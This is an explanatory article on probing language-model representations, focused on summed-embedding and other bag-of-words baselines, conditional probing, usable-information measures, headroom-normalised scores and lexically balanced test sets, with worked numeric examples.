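# Bag-of-words baselines in representation probing: separating word content from learned composition

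## Probes, encoders and the summed-embedding baseline

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Researchers therefore train small classifiers, called probes, to predict particular properties of the text from the vectors. If a probe can predict from a sentence's vector whether the sentence is about the past, the vector contains information about tense. But that information may come only from words such as "yesterday" and "was", which indicate tense on their own, so a probe would do nearly as well with just a record of which words occur. Bag-of-words baselines measure how well a classifier does when given the words of each text without their order. In the summed-embedding baseline, the researcher adds together one fixed vector for each word and gives the sum to the same kind of probe.

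### Encoders, word vectors and probes

An encoder is a model that turns a phrase or sentence into one or more vectors. LSTMs, an older kind of network, read a sentence word by word and update a vector at each step. The final vector can represent the whole sentence. BERT and the GPT models use the transformer architecture and produce a vector for every word or word fragment at every layer. These vectors depend on context, so "hot" gets one vector in "hot tea" and another in "hot debate".

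A static word vector represents a word the same way in every context. Word2vec and GloVe are two well-known methods for making such vectors from large collections of text, and they give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Language models also contain static vectors, in the input embedding table. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in this table, and a token's entry is the same in every sentence.

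A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a property from the vectors of a frozen encoder, meaning one whose weights do not change. The researcher collects sentences with known labels, runs them through the encoder, trains the probe on some of the vectors and scores it on the rest. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) stated the premise that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vectors, then the vectors do not encode it, or at least not in a useful way. The probe should be small because a complex classifier might work the property out from other information in the vector. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this would make it doubtful whether the encoder had captured the property at all.

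A probe's raw accuracy doesn't show how much of its performance could be matched using word content alone. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 of a language model picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of test descriptions, where chance is 10%. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no model vectors, reached 54.6%. Most of the probe's gain over chance can therefore be matched using word counts alone. It is harder to say what explains the remaining nine points.

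### The formula and the lost order

For a text s with words w₁ to wₙ, and a static vector v(w) for each word w, the summed-embedding baseline is

b(s) = v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(wₙ)

and its average is b(s)/n. Addition gives the same total in any order, and reordering a sentence does not change n, so both are the same for every rearrangement of the same words. Another way to see this is to write the sum as a matrix product, as *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) does: b(s) = Ax, where the columns of A are the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary and x lists how often each word occurs in s. The counts in x contain no trace of order, so nothing computed from x can contain one either.

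Take three-dimensional vectors for three words:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 1) |
| bites | (0, 3, 1) |
| man | (1, 1, 0) |

"Dog bites man" gives (2 + 0 + 1, 0 + 3 + 1, 1 + 1 + 0) = (3, 4, 2). "Man bites dog" gives (1 + 0 + 2, 1 + 3 + 0, 0 + 1 + 1), which is also (3, 4, 2). Both averages are (1, 1.33, 0.67). A probe is a function, so it returns the same output for both sentences. If a test set consists entirely of such pairs, with opposite labels within each pair, every probe gets exactly half of the sentences right, no matter how many layers it has or how much data it is trained on.

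Summed embeddings don't encode word order, but a probe trained on them can still exploit regularities in ordinary text. Dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs, so a probe that has learned this pattern can predict the likelier reading without any information about who bit whom in a particular sentence. Ettinger and colleagues used the baseline to check their data. If it beats chance on a task that requires word order, the choice of words must be correlated with the answer, and the researcher should rebuild the dataset.

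### Composition and structure

Composition means deriving the meaning of a phrase or sentence from its words and the way they are combined. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about a turquoise giraffe that recites a sonnet and does not forgive a flight attendant. English readers understand this sentence without having seen it before, which would be impossible if they had to memorise the meaning of every sentence as a whole.

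*Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) starts from a principle of the linguist Barbara Partee, which has a loose and a strict version. In the loose version, the meaning p of a whole is some function of the meanings of its parts, p = f(u, v). A sum is such a function, so Mitchell and Lapata are right to call addition a model of composition. The strict version adds the syntactic relation R between the parts, p = f(u, v, R). Plain addition does not meet this version because it does not include R. The question of what an encoder has learned beyond its words concerns the strict version.

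A computation is structure-sensitive if its result depends on the grammatical relations between words, and not only on which words appear or which are adjacent. "The professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" describe the same event with the nouns in opposite order. To identify the helper in both, a system has to take the passive into account. The rule "the first noun is the helper" uses word order, which a sum of embeddings discards, but it gets the passive sentence wrong. So an encoder may well beat the baseline by using word order without being sensitive to structure.

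### What survives in a sum

Adding the word vectors of a short text mostly preserves the information about which words it contains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers, b(s) = Ax is a system of 300 equations in 100,000 unknowns, and infinitely many word lists x satisfy it if any weights are allowed. But a sentence uses only a handful of the available words, so almost every entry of x is zero, and a search for a solution with few non-zero entries often finds the true one. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018) tried this with a 100,000-word dictionary in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*. Looking up the words nearest to the averaged vector recovered two words. A standard regression method that favours sparse solutions recovered five, and a refined version that screened candidates over many settings recovered 36.

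The number of words that can be recovered from a summed embedding rises with its dimension and falls with the size of the dictionary. For a dictionary of 10,000 words, Summers-Stay and colleagues calculated that 11 words should be recoverable in most cases from 100 dimensions, 41 from 300 and 97 from 600. The words of a twenty-word sentence are therefore comfortably recoverable from a typical 300-dimensional sum, but not those of a full page. *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* gives the more general result that combined word vectors preserve essentially all the information in the counts.

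Recovery fails in the three-dimensional example if we add a fourth word, "child", with the vector (3, 1, 1), which equals "dog" plus "man". "Child bites" then also sums to (3, 4, 2). When there are more words than dimensions, such coincidences exist in principle, and the longer the text, the more word lists come close to the same total.

A probe is also much less powerful than a recovery algorithm, so it can miss information that is present in a summed embedding. Adi and colleagues used a probe to predict, from a sentence vector and a word vector, whether the word occurred in the sentence. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as sentences grew longer. Averaged word vectors did best on this task at 100 and 300 dimensions and worse at higher ones, even though a longer vector can hold more information.

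Besides the identities of the words, the sum contains whatever features their vectors hold. For a linear probe with weights a and constant c, the output is

a·b(s) + c = a·v(w₁) + … + a·v(wₙ) + c

which means that each word has a fixed score and the probe adds the scores up. If the vectors of approving adjectives lie close together, a word that the probe never met in training will probably get a sensible score too. This is enough for a lot of sentiment classification. "Not bad" is a problem, since "not" and "bad" each contribute the same amount wherever they stand. A nonlinear probe can do somewhat better, because it can react to the presence of both words at once, but it cannot tell whether "not" belonged to "bad" or to some other word in the sentence.

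Summed and averaged embeddings also retain some information about sentence length. Mitchell and Lapata note that sum and average are equivalent when vectors are compared by cosine, which measures only direction. A probe can also use magnitude, so the choice between them can matter. The coordinates of word vectors are scattered roughly around zero and partly cancel when added. If the words were unrelated, the magnitude of the sum of n word vectors would grow about as fast as √n, and that of the average would shrink as 1/√n. Adi and colleagues found this shrinkage in averaged vectors, and their probe predicted sentence length far better than chance. Accuracy dropped only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so magnitude is a more likely source of the length information than words typical of long or short sentences.

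### Which vectors to add

The formula doesn't specify which word vectors v to use, and the choice can change the answer. *Still a Pain in the Neck* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2019) lists the training data of the models it compares: 100 billion words of news for word2vec, 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire for GloVe, 16 billion words for fastText (which also uses fragments of words), and 3.3 billion for BERT. An encoder that beats a sum of GloVe vectors may do so only because it contains more information about individual words. A sum of word2vec vectors might hide a real advantage of BERT, because word2vec was trained on about thirty times as much text. Adi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training the word vectors and the LSTM encoder on the same million Wikipedia sentences and comparing them at equal sizes.

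That option is rarely available with a large language model, so the usual substitute is the model's own input embeddings, which share its training text and vocabulary. *From Encoding to Generation* includes a probe on them, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) likewise uses layer 0 as a baseline. The drawback is that later layers can add information about the words themselves. If the model splits "giraffe" into two fragments and its early layers combine them into a representation of an animal, a probe on a later layer will outperform one on the input embeddings at a question about animals, even if the sentence's grammar plays no part.

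One solution to this problem, which takes more computing, is to run the model on each word separately and sum the resulting vectors. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) ran the model on single words to find out how much context contributed to its probes. Summing such vectors would let the baseline use the model's processing of each word without any information from the other words. This seems a fairer comparison for a claim about composition, at least where the model gives sensible vectors for isolated words, which is not guaranteed for a model trained on running text.

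### Other things called a baseline

Papers on probing use the word "baseline" for several quite different comparisons.

| Baseline | What the classifier works from | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing; it always gives the commonest label | Imbalance among the labels |
| Shuffled labels | Real vectors, labels in random order | Leaks and flukes in the procedure |
| Random label per word | Real vectors, one arbitrary label for each word | The probe's capacity to memorise words |
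| Random vectors | Noise, real labels | What labels alone make possible |
| Untrained encoder | Vectors from the same architecture with random weights | The effect of architecture without learning |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | The text, no model vectors | What the words predict |
| Summed embeddings | The sum or average of static word vectors | What the words and their stored features predict |

Always guessing the most common class is a weak baseline, but it can score higher than uniform random guessing. In the eight-class length task of Adi and colleagues, it scored 20.1%, while random guessing would average 12.5%. Probes with shuffled labels should score near chance, and in *From Encoding to Generation* they scored 10.6%, against a chance level of 10.0%.

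*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* tests whether a probe relies only on recognising words by assigning each word an arbitrary part of speech and retraining the probe. A probe that did so would learn the false tags as easily as the true ones, so a clear drop in performance suggests that the original probe used something more general. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) keeps the true labels but replaces BERT's vectors with random ones of the same dimensions and variance, which carry no information about the words. If a probe does better on BERT's vectors, they contain relevant information, but that information could be entirely lexical.

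Neither an untrained encoder nor a bag of words has learned to combine words, but the encoder can still be sensitive to word order. An LSTM with random weights processes a sentence from left to right and will in general give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" different vectors. It can therefore score higher than the summed embeddings, so a trained encoder has to beat the untrained one before any of its gain over the sum can be credited to training.

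The baseline most similar to the summed embedding is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across all texts. A linear classifier on TF-IDF features can set each word's weight freely, whereas a linear probe on summed embeddings has to give similar weights to words with similar vectors. This constraint helps with rare words but hurts when near-synonyms have different labels. In the emotion task, the TF-IDF classifier and the probe on input embeddings scored almost the same, at 54.6% and 54.5%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives "not bad" as an example of what bag-of-words features cannot capture, but its TF-IDF baseline is not strictly a bag of words, because it also counts pairs of adjacent words, and "not bad" is such a pair. These counts retain a little local word order, which a sum of single-word vectors discards.

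### Addition as a theory of phrase meaning

Researchers used vector addition to model meaning long before anyone used it as a control for probes. By the late 1990s they were averaging word vectors to grade essays and to measure how coherent a text is. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, called averaging the most common method of combining word vectors and objected to it with two sentences from Landauer and colleagues that contain the same words. In one, an office worker has a drinking problem, and in the other, a drunken office manager hits a colleague with a bottle.

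Mitchell and Lapata compared component-wise addition and multiplication of word vectors. In their toy example, the components count how often a word occurs near "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey". "Horse" is (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and "run" is (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). The sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and the product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). Multiplication emphasizes contexts the two words share, such as "gallop", and gives zero for any context that either word lacks. Like addition, it gives the same result whatever the word order.

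For the test, 49 volunteers judged how similar pairs of short sentences were, for example whether "the fire glowed" is closer to "the fire burned" or to "the fire beamed". Addition predicted their ratings poorly, with a correlation of only 0.04, lower than the 0.08 from ignoring the noun altogether. Multiplication reached 0.17, and the volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.40.

The results in the 2010 article were more mixed. With vectors built from co-occurrence counts, multiplication again scored higher on adjective–noun, noun–noun and verb–object phrases, at 0.46, 0.49 and 0.37 against 0.36, 0.39 and 0.30 for addition. With vectors from a topic model, which describes each word by the subjects it tends to go with, addition scored 0.37, 0.45 and 0.40 and multiplication 0.25, 0.45 and 0.34. Topic vectors consist mostly of zeros, and multiplying by zero discards information.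 How well addition performs therefore depends on the vectors being added, which is another reason to take care over v. Apart from word order, Mitchell and Lapata also objected to addition in principle, because a sum blends its parts and a brown cow is not halfway between brown and a cow.

As word vectors improved, adding them together became hard to beat. In *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2015), Wieting and colleagues trained several architectures to give paraphrases similar vectors. LSTMs did best on data like their training data, but averaging word vectors beat them by a wide margin on different data. As *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings* (2017) recounts, neither overfitting nor the change from short training phrases to full test sentences explained the LSTMs' weaker results on other data. The LSTM did very well on sentiment, as one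 might expect of a task where negation matters.

Arora, Liang and Ma then removed the need for labelled training data in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for sentence embeddings* (2017). Their method averages the word vectors, giving frequent words less weight, and removes a direction common to all the sentence vectors. The weighting improved results on textual similarity by about 10% to 30%, and the method beat trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs. It is still a sum with each word's weight fixed in advance, so it ignores word order, as the plain average does. Aldarmaki and Diab also found, in *Evaluation of unsupervised compositional representations* (2018), that weighted averaging could outperform context-sensitive models on most of their benchmarks, though structural features were useful for certain classification tasks.

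Addition still fails as an account of how language works, because it can't distinguish sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as those about the office manager and the bottle. But a sum of good word vectors is a strong baseline on tasks drawn from ordinary text. *No Training Required*, which tested sentence encoders with random weights, reports that it was unclear how much trained sentence encoders improved on the raw word vectors, if at all, or which part of the encoders was responsible for any improvement.

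## How to measure the gap between an encoder and the baseline

In the emotion task, the probe on the language model scored nine points higher than the classifier that used only word counts. This difference is the simplest estimate of what the model adds to the words. The estimate is too low if the model's vectors have lost some information about the words. It also doesn't show how many points a model could have gained, so nine might be most of the possible gain or very little of it. Researchers have proposed a measure for each problem.

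In the formulas below, B is the sum of a sentence's word embeddings, E is the encoder's vector for the sentence, and S is a probe's score on sentences it was not trained on. The floor is the best score possible with restricted information, such as the words without their order, and the ceiling is the best score possible with the full input.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
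| Baseline gap | S(E) − S(B) | Is the property easier to predict from the encoder's vectors than from the summed embeddings? |
| Conditional gain | S(B and E) − S(B) | Do the encoder's vectors help a probe that already has the summed embeddings? |
| Recovered share | (S(E) − floor) / (ceiling − floor) | How much of the possible improvement over the words does the encoder achieve? |

### The baseline gap

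A clearly positive baseline gap means the encoder makes the property easier to predict. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because encoders lose information about words, or at least store it in a form that a small probe can't use. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. A probe on averaged fastText vectors was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a probe on sentence vectors from a bidirectional LSTM that took the same fastText vectors as input and had been trained to translate English into French.

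If a task requires both words and word order, an encoder's loss of word information can cancel out a real gain in order information. Suppose a probe must identify which of four equally common sentences it has been given. The summed embedding preserves the verb but not the order of the nouns, while a hypothetical encoder has kept that order but lost the verb.

| Sentence | Information in the summed embedding | Information in the encoder's vector |
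|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | bites | dog first |
| Man bites dog | bites | man first |
| Dog helps man | helps | dog first |
| Man helps dog | helps | man first |

Either vector alone narrows the choice to two sentences, so each probe scores 50% and the baseline gap is zero. But a probe on both vectors gets every sentence right, because the encoder supplies the information that the summed embedding lacks. The baseline gap does not show this contribution.

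### Conditional probing and usable information

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy. They train one probe on the baseline joined end to end with the encoder's vector and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. In the example, this gives 100% − 50% = 50 points. The difference measures what the encoder adds to the baseline, so the encoder isn't penalized for discarding the verb.

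*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides the theory behind the method. In standard information theory, the mutual information between two things is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This definition assumes unlimited computing power, so an enemy's encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does. Usable information is the part that a particular family of predictors can extract. The encrypted messages contain almost no usable information for anyone who can't break the code, and decrypting them creates some.

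In probing, the predictors are the probes. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and let f(y | r) be the probability that a probe f gives to the correct label y when its input is r. Then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | r) that any probe in V can reach

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y) is the same average for probes that have no input. The unit is the bit. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of one half has one bit of uncertainty left, and a probe that gives it a probability of one has none. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains, a vector can contain a lot of information in total but little that a linear probe can use, if it stores the property in a highly nonlinear form.

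When bits are the score, the baseline gap estimates

I_V(E → Y) − I_V(B → Y)

and conditional probing estimates

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, E)

If four sentences are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty about which one was chosen. The encoder vector and the baseline vector each remove one bit on their own, so the baseline gap is 1 − 1 = 0. One bit of uncertainty remains given the baseline vector alone and none remains given both vectors, so the conditional gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

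Subtracting the baseline gap from the conditional gain leaves H_V(Y | E) − H_V(Y | B, E), which is what the baseline adds to the encoder. This difference can't be negative, because a probe can always ignore an extra input by giving it zero weight. The conditional gain is therefore never smaller than the baseline gap, and the two are equal when the baseline adds nothing to the encoder.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo, which has two LSTM layers above its static embeddings, and RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer. They used linear probes and took each model's own static embeddings as the baseline. In ELMo, the baseline gap for part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by the baseline gap. Conditional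 probing showed that only the information already available from the static embeddings fades, and that the information that depends on context remains accessible much deeper into the network.

Conditioning made less difference elsewhere. For grammatical relations it reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers, and for names and sentiment it left the results unchanged. Only the sentiment baseline was an average over the whole sentence, and the other four tasks used the static vector of a single word, so the experiment shows that conditioning can matter but not how often it matters for summed embeddings. The sentiment results also give an idea of the estimation error. In theory the conditional gain can't be smaller than the baseline gap, but in ELMo's first layer the gain was 0.17 bits and the gap was 0.18.

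### The limit set by the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took a different approach, with no restriction on the probe. They define the gain as

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where T is the property, R is the encoder's vector for a word in its sentence, I is ordinary mutual information and c is a control function, which removes information from R. Their control functions remove the context, by mapping the vector back to its word and then to a static vector for that word. Since c(R) is computed from R alone, it can't contain anything that R lacks. The gain therefore can't be negative, and it equals the conditional information I(T; R | c(R)). With an unlimited probe, in other words, the baseline gap and the conditional gain are the same. This relies on different sentences having different vectors, which is almost certain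 for a real encoder, though not true of the imaginary one above.

An encoder computes its vectors from a sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about any property than the sentence does. If every sentence gets different vectors, no information is lost either. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does, and so do those of an untrained encoder that gives every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure how much a word's context helps to determine its part of speech. This is a fact about the language, so the result would be the same for any such encoder.

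Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the probe that performs best, however complex it is, to get as close as possible to the true mutual information. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText vectors in eleven languages. For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages, and the largest was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean. In the other six it was negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. The theory rules out negative gains, so they attribute these to limited training data. For grammatical relations the gain was positive in every language, but never more than about 12%.

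They also tried giving each word a random initial vector and training it only on the part-of-speech labels. Against this baseline, BERT's part-of-speech gains ranged from 7% to 31%. In English the gain was 11.4%, compared with 4.4% against fastText. The features stored in a good static vector thus accounted for more than half of BERT's apparent advantage.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but draw the opposite conclusion. Assigning each sentence a unique arbitrary number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, yet BERT's vectors are far more useful. They argue that researchers should therefore estimate how accessible an encoder makes a property, not mutual information. This seems right if the question is what an encoder has learned. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. However, when the probe is restricted,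 the result depends on which probes are allowed.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gap of five points is small if the words alone give 40% and the full sentence would allow 95%. It is nearly everything if those limits are 88% and 94%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore divides the gap by the headroom:

U = (S(E) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For numerical targets, the scores are R² values, where R² is the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. The researcher declares in advance which information counts as simple. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from that information alone, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from the whole input. U is 0 for a probe that matches the floor and 1 for a probe that reaches the ceiling.

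Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose the target depends on the words and on a hidden fact, such as which noun is the subject. If the hidden fact hardly affects the target, the floor rises towards the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. For example, if almost every sentence has only singular nouns or only plural nouns, a probe can predict whether the subject is singular without finding the subject. If the hidden fact can't be determined from the input, the ceiling falls towards the floor, which is weak identification. In "Visiting relatives can be boring", the relatives could be guests or hosts, so if the label records what the speaker meant, even a perfect reader has to guess. In both cases a good encoder will score about the same as the words alone.

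Garg tested the method on a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. Small transformers learned to combine the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. For each study, the input gave an estimate of the effect and its sampling variance σᵢ², the noise expected from a study of that size. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that was not in the input. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model had to infer τ² from how widely the estimates were scattered. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight. Garg calculated the floor from the sampling variances alone and the ceiling from both the variances and the estimates.

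The models trained on data in which most of the variation came from real differences between studies. Garg then tested them on data in which most of it was sampling noise. These are the results for the largest model:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

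The probe's score fell, but so did its ceiling, mainly because noisier estimates contain less information about τ². The probe recovered about the same share of what was left, since the difference between 0.78 and 0.82 is within the variation between training runs. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's representation got worse. The model's predictions did get worse. Their error rose twelvefold, and went from about the same as that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to about twice as large.

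Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. With linear probes, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain divided by the headroom is 0.95 on both datasets. Garg proposes this ratio as a conditional version of U. It also solves the problem of lost word information, which affects U as much as it affects the baseline gap. In the four-sentence example, the floor is 50% and the ceiling is 100%, so an encoder that supplies everything the words lack has a U of zero, but a conditional U of one.

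### A worked example

Conneau and colleagues give a human bound for each of their ten tasks, which can serve as a rough ceiling. Tree depth is the number of levels of nested phrases, top constituents are the sentence's highest-level phrases, and tense refers to the main verb. The table compares the scores of averaged fastText vectors with those of the translation encoder, in per cent.

| Task | Baseline | Encoder | Human bound | Baseline gap | Headroom | Recovered share |
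|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 51.7 | 84.0 | 14.6 | 46.9 | 31 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 87 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 0.4 | −4.1 | meaningless |

The recovered share of the headroom is 14.6 / 46.9 = 0.31 for tree depth and 13.8 / 15.9 = 0.87 for top constituents, even though the encoder's gap over the baseline is almost the same on both tasks.

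On tense, the baseline scores above the supposed ceiling, so the formula gives −10% even though the encoder did slightly better than the baseline. An encoder that did worse than the baseline would have got a positive share.

A probe can exceed the bound because the bound measures how accurate the labels are. Conneau and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to produce the labels, and one of them checked 200 test sentences for each task to estimate the proportion labelled correctly. A person who always gave the right tense would therefore agree with about 85% of the labels. But a probe is trained and scored on the parser's labels, so it can score higher by reproducing errors that follow a pattern. One encoder in the study had learned to output the same parser's analyses. It reached 95.1% on whether the subject is singular or plural, where the bound was 88.0%, and Conneau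 and colleagues concluded that it had learned to mimic the parser's errors.

A sample of 200 sentences also leaves a margin of error of about five points either way. This matters little when the headroom is large, as with tree depth, where moving the bound by five points changes the share to 28% or 35%. It matters more for top constituents, where raising the bound by five points reduces the share to 66% and lowering it by five pushes the share above 100%.

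Under Garg's definition, the ceiling for these tasks would be 100% instead of the human bound, because the full input determines the labels completely. The parser works them out from the sentence alone. The shares would then be 23% for tree depth, 43% for top constituents and 4% for tense. The encoder still recovers more on top constituents than on tree depth, but less than twice as much, compared with nearly three times under the human bound. A ceiling of 100% is probably the better choice because no probe can exceed it, but an encoder would then have to capture the parser's mistakes to reach it.

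### Probe capacity, vector size and training data

All three measures depend on the probe. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) describes probing as measuring what a representation makes accessible to a specified family of predictors, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that accuracy is sensitive to the probe's capacity, the amount of data and the training settings. In the worked example, where the probes are small neural networks, the baseline gap is larger on tree depth (14.6 points) than on top constituents (13.8). Conneau and colleagues also trained linear probes, and with these the gap is larger on top constituents (17.4 points) than on tree depth (13.4).

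With a linear probe, an encoder can show a conditional gain even if it contains no information about word order. For example, a linear probe on a summed embedding can't respond specifically to "not" and "bad" occurring together. An encoder that detected this pair in any order would make that information usable to the probe, even though it ignored word order. With a nonlinear probe, which can detect the pair by itself, the gain would shrink or disappear. Attributing a gain to word order therefore requires checking that it survives a more powerful probe on the baseline.

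But a powerful probe may do the combining itself. Suppose the question about the four sentences is whether the man ends up better off than the dog. The answer is yes for "man bites dog" and "dog helps man", and no for the other two. Neither the verb nor the order alone predicts the answer, and a linear probe on both vectors gains nothing, because changing the verb reverses the effect of the order. A neural network with a hidden layer can learn the rule and so gains a full bit. The encoder supplied the order of the nouns, but the probe combined it with the verb. Reporting results for both kinds of probe makes it easier to tell whether the encoder or the probe did the combining.

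The choice of predictor affects the recovered share through the floor and ceiling too. Garg selects the best from the same set of linear and nonlinear predictors for the floor, the ceiling and the probe. If the predictor is too weak to reach the true floor or ceiling, the recovered share comes out too high. In the simulated studies, a linear predictor gave a ceiling of 0.63 for the original data, when the true ceiling was 0.82. Using linear predictors throughout gave a recovered share of 0.95, compared with 0.78 using the exact floor and ceiling.

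Longer vectors can hold more information, but they also give the probe more weights to fit. Conneau and colleagues found that larger sentence vectors improved the results of an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not those of the translation encoder. Conditional probing adds zeros to the baseline so that both probes have the same number of inputs, but a probe can't overfit to zeros, so the comparison is still not quite equal. Replacing the zeros with encoder vectors from other, randomly chosen sentences can test for this, because those vectors have the right size and typical values but no information about the sentence in question. If the score drops, the extra inputs are causing overfitting, and the conditional gain is probably an underestimate.

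More training data reduces the error in each score. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data, and it is larger for more flexible probes. In a difference between two scores, part of the error can cancel out. For the gain of Pimentel and colleagues,

estimated gain = true gain + baseline probe's shortfall − encoder probe's shortfall

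where a shortfall is the number of bits by which a probe falls short of the best possible prediction. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that the error is small when both probes fit about equally well. If the encoder's vectors are longer or harder to decode, its probe will usually need more data, and a small dataset will make the gain look too small or even negative.

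These errors affect the recovered share more when the headroom is small. In the worked example, with the human bound as the ceiling, a two-point error in the encoder's score changes its recovered share by about 4 percentage points on tree depth and 13 on top constituents. One precaution is to train the probes on half of the data and then on all of it. If the gap is still changing, the dataset is too small to determine the size of the gap.

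## Tests that hold the words fixed

The recovered share depends on a floor that researchers usually have to estimate. They can avoid estimating it by building a lexically balanced task, in which the words do not predict the label. The floor is then chance, and a score reliably above chance must come from something other than word content. The summed-embedding baseline should also score at chance, so researchers can use it to check that the data are balanced.

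### Where leaks come from

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to include every sentence in both orders with opposite labels, as with the dog and the man. This works only if both sentences in a pair are in the test set. If a random split puts one in the training data, a probe that has memorised it will give the wrong answer for the other, and the baseline can fall below chance.

It is easy to miss a leak when writing such sentences. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed a test of negation with sentences like these:

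- the professor that did not like the school recommended the researcher
- the professor that liked the school did not recommend the researcher

The probe has to decide whether the professor recommended anyone. The two sentences use almost the same words, but one contains "recommended" and the other "recommend". The baseline, a probe on summed embeddings, could score above chance by learning that the bare verb goes with negation. Writing "is recommending" and "is not recommending" removes this cue.

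A bag-of-words baseline at chance is reassuring only if its probe is strong enough to detect the clues that word content provides. If professors usually do the helping but students usually do the calling, the noun and verb together help predict who is acting, and a linear probe could miss this.

### The school as agent or patient

The agent of a verb performs the action, and the patient undergoes it. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell if "school" was the agent or the patient in simple active and passive sentences that all contained the word. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe, on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500.

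Averaged GloVe vectors scored 47.98%, and averaged Paragram vectors, which are trained on paraphrases, scored 48.57%. With 500 test sentences, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so both results are consistent with chance. Skip-Thought, a recurrent network trained to predict the sentences before and after its input, scored 91.15%. All three methods scored 100% when the probe only had to detect the word "school", so the averages still encoded the word's presence.

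Skip-Thought's score shows that its vectors contain information about order. It is weaker evidence about roles, because the words next to "school" are enough to solve the task:

| Pattern | Example | Role of the school |
|---|---|---|
| "school", then an active verb | the school hired the professor | Agent |
| "by the school" | the professor was hired by the school | Agent |
| An active verb, then "the school" | the professor hired the school | Patient |
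| "school was" | the school was hired by the professor | Patient |

A probe can learn these four patterns without learning how the passive works in general. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledged that simple word-order heuristics could work here and suggested adding relative clauses. For example, "The professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the string "the school recommended", but the professor did the recommending.

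### Semantic roles in generated sentences

For their 2018 tests, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that generates many test sentences. The researcher specifies part of an event, such as a professor helping someone, and lists any words that the sentence must or must not contain. The program puts the event into a main clause or a relative clause, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". It fills the remaining slots with the available nouns, verbs, tenses and voices, and applies fixed grammatical rules. Because the program starts from the event, the correct label is available without human annotation.

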